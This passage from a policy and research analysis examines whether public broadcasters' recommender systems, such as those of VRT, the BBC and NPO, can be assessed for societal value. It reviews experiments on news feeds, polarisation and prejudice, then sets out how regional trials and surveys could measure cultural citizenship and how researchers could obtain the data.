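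The contract didn't end the argument about success either. Some of VRT's data analysts thought that broadening people's tastes got in the way of an effective recommender. The manager of VRT MAX said that colleagues in the data team now had other priorities, and a channel manager asked about the service, "when are we happy?" One director wanted to give programmes with public value more weight, so that a programme about how sport builds communities would count for more than a football match. That would bring VRT closer to NPO's approach, with staff setting the weights.

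The study suggests that regulation can affect how broadcasters pursue breadth. VRT's contract gave its staff a definition of breadth and a regulator that asked about it, while the BBC's staff had to find their own definition and put more emphasis on growth and avoiding harm. But the BBC has about 13 times VRT's revenue and a more personalised service, so the contract may not explain all of the difference. The interviews also describe what managers intended rather than what viewers watched. Since iPlayer requires users to sign in, the BBC could calculate VRT's taste score for its own viewers, which would show whether the two approaches lead to different viewing.

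### What the BBC and Ofcom report

Ofcom has assessed the BBC's performance every year since 2017 against the public purposes in the Charter. These purposes include impartial news, learning for people of all ages, and the duty to reflect, represent and serve the UK's diverse communities, which is the closest to cultural citizenship. The 2024/25 report comes with data on how well the BBC delivered each purpose. Ofcom (2025) found that 83% of adults used the BBC every week.

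In its response to the current review of its Charter, the BBC said that 94% of people used it each month but fewer than 80% of households contributed to its funding, according to the trade publication IBC. The 94% is compatible with the lower figure of 83%, because someone who listens to one bulletin a month counts towards the 94% but may not count towards the 83%. Both figures measure reach, the simplest of the four measures from 2004.

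Ofcom also surveys the public. In May 2025, C21Media reports, 70% of regular viewers of BBC television news rated it highly for accuracy, though this leaves out people who rarely watch. After a review in 2025, Ofcom combined its BBC survey with its survey on public service media in general. This should make it easier to compare the BBC with other broadcasters, but may make it harder to follow trends from earlier years.

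Such figures describe the BBC as a whole. If the share of people in Northern Ireland who feel that the BBC represents them rose from 50% to 55%, Ofcom couldn't tell whether better programmes, better recommendations or something unrelated had caused it. It would help to also ask respondents how they found the programmes they watched, and the BBC could add the viewing records of those who agreed to share them.

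### The next Charter

The BBC's current Charter expires at the end of 2027. The government's consultation paper, *Britain's Story* (2025), sets out a vision of a BBC that provides "shared spaces" and in which everyone can see themselves reflected. These two aims match the two sides of cultural citizenship, common experience and recognition. The government also asked the Charter review to consider how the BBC can use technology for the public good, including for social cohesion, and promised a white paper with its preferred policies in 2026.

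By early December 2026 the government had still not settled its plans, so the UK had no equivalent of VRT's duty. Much of the public argument was about money. Inquisitr's *Netflix subscribers would pay £180 BBC licence fee under Nandy plan* (2026) describes a Sunday Times report that subscribers to streaming services would have to pay the fee from 2028, whether or not they watch the BBC. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the government hadn't decided (Hibbs, 2026, *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*).

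A fee of that kind would make societal value much more important. Reach and viewing time can't justify charging someone who never uses the BBC, but a benefit to society could. Parliament already relies on such benefits in its argument for the BBC. In UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026), a committee of MPs lists support for the creative economy, the development of talent, social cohesion and trusted information that supports democracy. The first two are benefits to industry, which can be partly measured through spending and jobs. The other two are benefits to society, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

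According to Telecompaper's *UK govt publishes consultation on future of TV distribution*, the government is also considering whether to require social media and video platforms to give more prominence to news from public service broadcasters and other trustworthy providers, for instance by placing it at the top of people's feeds.

A requirement that builds on VRT's contract could oblige the BBC to define what its recommenders should achieve for the public, publish the results and let Ofcom review them. But the Charter shouldn't fix a formula for success, because of Goodhart's law and because ministers would then control the definition. Ofcom could instead require random comparison groups, which would help show whether the recommenders caused an increase in any score.

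This would cost money that the BBC is trying to save. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, has warned that further savings could reduce the BBC's data capability, according to *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings* (Priestley, 2026). A House of Lords committee argued in September that any new Charter duties need matching funds or an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere, according to *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach* (UK Parliament, 2026).

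The BBC has proposed opening iPlayer to the UK's other public service broadcasters and their commercial services, IBC reports, which could make the issue more pressing. The BBC's recommender would then affect how many people find ITV's and Channel 4's programmes as well as its own. An algorithm optimised for clicks could favour whichever broadcaster is already most popular on iPlayer, probably the BBC. The others would have good reason to demand figures on how often it showed their programmes, and to whom.

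## Experiments on whether recommendations change citizens

The randomized trials that ARD and the BBC ran on their recommenders measured only clicks. In their own experiments, academic researchers have also asked people afterwards what they knew and how they felt about others. Most of these experiments used news apps or social media feeds instead of a public broadcaster's catalogue, and most found small effects or none.

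Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to the 52nd percentile, and an effect of 0.2 would move them to the 58th.

### One session with a Dutch news app

*It ain't easy* (Mattis, Masur and colleagues, 2024) tested two of the RADio measures, activation and alternative voices, on real readers. In mid-2023, 715 people in the Netherlands were randomly assigned to one of six versions of a news feed. The feeds used either more or less emotionally activating language and gave minorities a small, medium or large presence. According to notes on a conference talk in Snurb (2024), *Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification*, the articles were about a proposed transgender law, and people explored them in a test app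 before voting on the issue.

The team measured support for the policy, tolerance of the outcome, tolerance of other groups, and political participation. After the team controlled for people's background and existing attitudes, the differences between the feeds had at best very small effects on any of these. Extreme versions of the feeds may also have made readers less satisfied.

The result rules out large effects of a single session, but not small ones. With 715 people split evenly between two versions, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.05. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. If an article by a transgender activist made some readers more supportive and as many others less supportive by the same amount, the average would not change.

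### Five weeks in Switzerland

An earlier experiment found a much bigger effect but had very few participants. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, in *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, built an app with articles from Swiss news outlets across the political spectrum and hid which outlet each article came from. The software gave each article a political position based on its readers' average views. For five weeks, one group received articles close to their own views, another received articles from the whole spectrum, and a control group saw the newest articles first.

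The group that saw the diverse feed agreed more than the control group with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views". The team reports that the diverse feed accounted for about 10% of the variation in tolerance, with a stronger effect among conservatives. It found no effect on political participation or on a combined score of self-reported political knowledge, interest and confidence.

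The paper describes a smaller increase in tolerance among liberals, but its published model implies a decrease among the most liberal users. At the most conservative end of the political scale, the diverse group is ahead of the control group by 1.44 points out of five. That lead falls by 2.57 points across the scale. It is only 0.16 points in the middle, and the most liberal users of the diverse feed would be 1.13 points less tolerant than similar people in the control group.

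Only 28 people in the diverse group reached the final survey, along with 35 in the narrow group and 88 in the control group. The team had recruited 265 people but invited only those who had used the app for at least three hours or rated many articles. It also asked about tolerance only at the end. If the diverse feed had irritated intolerant users so much that they quit the app, the remaining users would have looked more tolerant even though nobody had changed.

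The groups also didn't differ in how diverse they thought their news was. People may be influenced by something they don't notice, but this result makes it harder to say what caused the difference.

### An election in Lower Saxony

The same researchers tested a similar app during the October 2022 state election in Lower Saxony, Germany (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations*; Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023, *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, a poster). For four weeks, 65 people saw the news as published and 78 saw a feed that prioritized small parties.

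The second feed led people to read more about the Greens, the Liberals and the smallest parties. The two groups also differed in what they knew about the Liberals and the far right, and the team concludes that people learn more about small parties when they see more news about them. The groups didn't differ in party preferences. They did differ in votes for the Social Democrats, but the team's analysis linked this to people's party preferences and not to the feed.

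The poster concludes that political news is unlikely to sway preferences or votes. That is too strong a conclusion from an experiment with 143 people, which would usually miss any effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. The 2023 paper also reports that heavy reading about a party can change readers' attitudes to its issues, but people chose how much to read, so their attitudes may have come before the reading.

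An experiment that changes which political news people see could influence an election. In the plan for Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News*, the group that would see extra news about the large parties was 1.4 times the size of the others, so that no party would gain an advantage overall. A public broadcaster with a duty of impartiality would need similar precautions.

### Knowledge is easier to change than attitudes

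People learn from news that a recommender makes prominent. *Nudges for News Recommenders*, by Mattis, Heitz and colleagues, reports a seven-day experiment with a British news app in which environmental articles were placed higher in the feed and highlighted. People selected more of these articles, spent longer reading them and remembered more of their content. Rewriting the articles in simpler language made no significant difference. Mattis's doctoral thesis, *Nudging News Engagement*, which includes this experiment, gives the typical size of such effects. For example, people were 1.5 times as likely to click on a promoted article.

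Better recall of the promoted articles doesn't necessarily mean people know more overall. Someone who reads ten articles a day and replaces two about the economy with two about the environment may have exchanged one kind of knowledge for another, so a broadcaster would need to test knowledge of both topics.

Giving people news they might not otherwise see avoids some of this problem. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks with notifications switched on. One group followed news organisations and the other followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art. The news group knew more about current affairs afterwards.

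The size of these experiments limits how small an effect they could detect. The last column gives the smallest difference that each had an 80% chance of detecting, calculated from the group sizes alone. Controlling for people's characteristics would lower these figures somewhat.

| Experiment | Length | People compared | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch news app | One session | About 357 and 358 | 0.21 |
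| Swiss news app | Five weeks | 28 and 88 | 0.61 |
| Lower Saxony election | Four weeks | 65 and 78 | 0.47 |
| Instagram and WhatsApp news | Two weeks | About 1,700 each, if the groups were equal | 0.10 |

### Larger trials on social media

Researchers have run much larger experiments on social media, mostly in the United States. During the 2020 US election, some worked with Meta to change Facebook and Instagram users' feeds. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that showing people neither fewer posts from like-minded sources nor fewer reshared posts made them less polarised.

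Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for such results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching to the chronological feed. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

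If a broadcaster such as VRT tested taste-broadening by turning it off for long-standing users, they might keep the habits they had formed while using it, and the comparison would understate the feature's effect. New users, or people in a place where the feature hasn't launched, would provide a cleaner test.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives to the usual rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that reordered, replaced or added posts for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One version promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

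Together, the five versions reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combined people's feelings about the two parties with how comfortable they would be with friends from the other side. On scales from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the opposing one shrank by about 1.5 points, and general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. The team found no effect on empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

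The version that added news made people less polarised but, unlike the experiment in France and Germany, did not make them better informed. Participants in France and Germany had agreed to follow news accounts and received notifications, while the American feeds contained at most 15% news, which people could scroll past. The American trial also changed only what people saw on computers, although most social media use happens on phones. A public broadcaster that puts a documentary on its start page is closer to the American case, since nobody has agreed to watch it.

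In another experiment around the 2024 election, 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky received one of three feeds for eight weeks. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), a feed that maximised engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users thought their network was more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. A third feed, which limited the influence of extreme users, made those perceptions more accurate. But the engagement feed didn't significantly change what its users posted, liked or shared.

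### Series, songs and a radio drama

Films and series are closer to cultural citizenship than political posts are, and there is some evidence that they can reduce prejudice. In *Entertainment-Education Effectively Reduces Prejudice* (2018), the psychologists Sohad Murrar and Markus Brauer randomly assigned white participants in the United States to watch a sitcom with relatable Muslim characters or one with an all-white cast. Those who saw the Muslim characters were less prejudiced afterwards, and still were four weeks later. In a second experiment, a four-minute music video that portrayed Arabs and Muslims as likeable reduced prejudice more than either of two established methods did.

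In these experiments, researchers chose what people watched, whereas a recommender only makes people more likely to watch something. If watching a series reduces prejudice by 0.3 standard deviations, and promoting it raises the share of users who watch from 2% to 5%, the average effect of the promotion is 0.3 × 0.03, or 0.009 standard deviations. A trial would need about 194,000 people in each group to detect this effect. The series could therefore be worth recommending even if no feasible experiment on the recommender would show an effect.

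The closest existing test of shared exposure predates these recommenders and is among the field experiments reviewed in *Opinion dynamics*. In Rwanda, where the 1994 genocide had divided communities, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) compared a radio drama about reconciliation with one about health. Groups from the same community listened to one of the dramas together for a year. Paluck reports in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* that the reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs. It did change what they thought other people considered acceptable, for example on marriage between groups, and how they behaved, including how openly they disagreed and how they cooperated.

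Like the Bluesky users, Paluck's listeners changed their view of other people's attitudes. Shared media could plausibly have this effect where separate pages could not, because it depends on knowing that others have heard the same thing. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the drama from the effect of listening in a group, since people who discuss any story together every month may learn what their neighbours think. It also took place in a country recovering from genocide, which is very different from Sweden or the Netherlands.

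### Why country comparisons can't isolate an algorithm

In *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy*, James Curran, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues (2009) compared the United States, the UK, Denmark and Finland by surveying people and analysing news coverage in each country. Public television gave more attention to public affairs. In countries with strong public broadcasters, people knew more about public affairs, and the knowledge gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups was narrower.

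*Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka et al., 2013) compared viewers within six countries, including the UK, Norway, Italy and Japan. On the whole, people who watched public television news knew more about current affairs than similar people who watched commercial news. The size of the advantage was related to how independent the broadcaster was and how much of its funding was public.

These studies support the case for public broadcasting, but they can't show what a recommender adds. Finland differs from the United States in its schools, newspapers, income inequality and electoral system as well as its television. With only four or six countries, researchers can't separate all these influences. Within a country, people who already follow politics may be more likely to choose public news, and statistical controls remove only the differences a survey measures.

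Both studies also measured television, where everyone watching a channel saw the same bulletin. Even if they were repeated with streaming data, it would be hard to isolate the algorithm's effect. A broadcaster that introduces a recommender usually redesigns its app and changes its catalogue at about the same time, and a national average combines the effects of all these changes with those of its radio stations and television channels. If political knowledge rose in Belgium after VRT launched its taste-broadening algorithm, the cause could just as well be an election.

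### What a trial of shared exposure needs

The trials on X, Bluesky and the other platforms changed the feeds of individuals whose friends and neighbours mostly kept theirs. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this design can't estimate the effect of changing everyone's feed. That platform-wide effect is the relevant one for commonality and overlap between users, because both describe a population.

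A trial of shared exposure therefore has to give everyone in a town or region the same version. Networks of friends would be better units, since people have friends elsewhere, but a broadcaster doesn't know who its users' friends are and has good reasons not to find out.

A useful trial would have at least three versions of the page, each assigned at random to whole regions:

- **Personalised:** the broadcaster's usual page.
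- **Promoted but separate:** everyone gets two promoted films about minority communities, but different people get different films.
- **Promoted and shared:** everyone in the region gets the same two films.

As long as the films come from the same category and appear in the same places, the two promoted versions have the same commonality score, because the metric measures familiarity with a category rather than with particular works. If people in regions with shared films felt more connected than those in regions with separate films, the trial would show that commonality misses something important. If both groups gained equally, watching the same film would matter less than Born suggests.

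In some regions, the shared page could also go to only half of the users. Researchers could then compare the other half with people in regions where nobody had it. Neither group would have seen the promoted films on its own page, so any difference would come from conversations and other indirect influence.

### How many regions

The cost of assigning whole regions is that a trial needs many more people. For a comparison of individuals, the number required in each group is approximately:

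n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If d is 0.05, n is about 6,270.

People in the same region resemble one another, because they share local news, schools and employers. Each extra person from the same region therefore adds less information than a person from somewhere new. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between regions. With m people surveyed in each region, the required number grows by a factor of:

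1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.02 and m is 500, the factor is 10.98. The trial then needs about 68,900 people in each group, or 138 regions. Surveying fewer people per region is far cheaper:

| People surveyed per region | People per group | Regions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12,400 | 249 |
| 100 | 18,700 | 187 |
| 500 | 68,900 | 138 |
| 2,000 | 257,000 | 129 |

The experiment needs at least about 126 regions, however many people the researchers survey. Comparing two versions of the recommender with 500 people per region takes 276 regions, almost all of Sweden's 290 municipalities. Comparing three versions takes 414, and Germany has only about 400 districts. Researchers could get more units by using smaller areas such as postcodes, but more people would then work or have friends in an area with a different version.

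A trial across Swedish Radio's local stations would be too small to reliably detect an effect as small as the one on polarisation in the American trial. If the broadcaster divided its 26 stations into two groups of 13 and surveyed 500 people in each area, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 standard deviations or more, which is six times that effect.

A trial would need fewer regions if researchers surveyed the same people before and after it, because they could subtract differences that already existed. If earlier answers explained half of the variation both within and between regions, the number of regions needed would fall from 138 to 69. The regions may also be more alike than the example assumes. If ρ were 0.005, the trial would need 44 regions per group.

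The effect could equally be smaller than 0.05. If only a quarter of residents use the platform and the effect is 0.05 among them and zero among everyone else, the average across all residents is 0.0125, and the trial needs 16 times as many people as it would to detect an effect of 0.05. Surveying only users would avoid this, but the new page may change who uses the platform. Researchers would do better to identify users before the trial starts and follow them whether or not they keep using it.

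A trial would also need to last for months, as the American one did, so people could get used to the change. The broadcaster could then extend the better version to every region, which would make the trial fairer to people who had to wait for it.

### What to ask people

No standard survey measures cultural citizenship, but existing questions cover parts of it. The European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe every two years, asks how emotionally attached they feel to their country, on a scale from 0 to 10. It also asks whether they belong to a group that faces discrimination there, and whether most people can be trusted. Researchers who use these questions in a trial could compare its results with national trends.

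Attachment to the country is only a partial measure of belonging. Cultural citizenship includes keeping one's own culture, so a trial that left a Frisian speaker feeling more Dutch and less Frisian wouldn't be a clear success. The survey should measure both attachments, with results reported separately for majority and minority groups.

The question about discrimination is a weak measure of recognition, because someone can face no discrimination and still never see people like themselves on television. Pakulski's definition suggests asking more directly how often respondents have recently seen people like themselves on screen, and whether those people were portrayed respectfully. ZDF's question about whether it takes people's concerns seriously is similar. In a trial, however, the questionnaire shouldn't mention the broadcaster until the end, because people who like ZDF may credit it with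 feelings they already had.

Cultural knowledge is easier to test. In 1989 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West measured how much people read by asking which authors' names they recognised from a list that included invented names to detect guessing. A broadcaster could do the same with films. If Ana ticks 12 of 20 real titles and 2 of 10 invented ones, her score is 60% minus 20%, or 40%. She could recognise a title from its poster, so the survey should also ask what happens in some of the films and about the communities they portray.

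The Rwandan and Bluesky experiments suggest also measuring people's beliefs about others. Respondents could estimate how many people in their town had seen a film, or how many would welcome a Sami family next door, and researchers could check these estimates against viewing figures and other people's answers. This would be the most direct test of Warner's idea that members of a public know others are paying attention to the same thing.

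Answers to a single question, such as the one on tolerance in the Swiss study, are noisy. If half of the variation in the answers is random error, a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations appears as 0.035, and the trial needs twice as many people to detect it. Averaging several questions on the same subject reduces the error. Researchers should also choose one main outcome for each part of cultural citizenship before the trial starts. With ten unrelated outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 40%.

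### Who can get the data?

Academic researchers can't run such a trial without a broadcaster's cooperation. The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to data, but mainly from very large online platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Under Article 40, researchers can apply through a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Detailed rules on these applications took effect in October 2025. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can also request data already public on the platform.

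The law requires researchers' requests for internal data to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to civic discourse, elections or media pluralism, or the measures platforms take against those risks. A project on whether recommendations strengthen cultural citizenship would therefore have to present its subject as a risk. Access to data also doesn't let researchers change what a platform shows, so they couldn't make YouTube assign regions to different pages.

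The same very large services have to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether a service meets its obligations under the act, but they don't measure benefits to citizens. The obligations include assessing risks, explaining the main criteria of its recommender and offering a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Meese and Herbertson point out that this lets users choose between a platform's personalised system and opting out of it, but gives them no say in what else the system could be designed to do.

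These duties hardly apply to public broadcasters. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes material at its users' request, as YouTube does. A broadcaster that streams programmes it has chosen is acting as a publisher, and a comment section alone doesn't make it a platform. Most broadcasters would be too small anyway. Sweden has fewer than 11 million inhabitants and the Netherlands about 18 million, so neither country's broadcaster could reach 45 million users at home. The BBC's home audience is outside the EU. Researchers could use the act to study how YouTube or TikTok recommends broadcasters' clips, but not how ARD Mediathek or NPO Start recommends the full programmes.

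For now, outside researchers depend on what broadcasters choose to share, such as the usage data that Hauck and colleagues published from ARD. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a platform built by researchers in the United States that has sent subscribers a personalised daily newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Outside researchers can use it to run experiments on real readers, such as testing ways of ranking news, but it can't create a shared experience in a town because its subscribers are scattered across the country.

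A regional trial would require less sensitive data than most research on recommenders. The broadcaster would have to tell researchers which page each region received and how many people there watched the promoted films. An independent survey organisation could put the remaining questions to residents who consent. Nobody outside the broadcaster would need to see an individual's viewing history.
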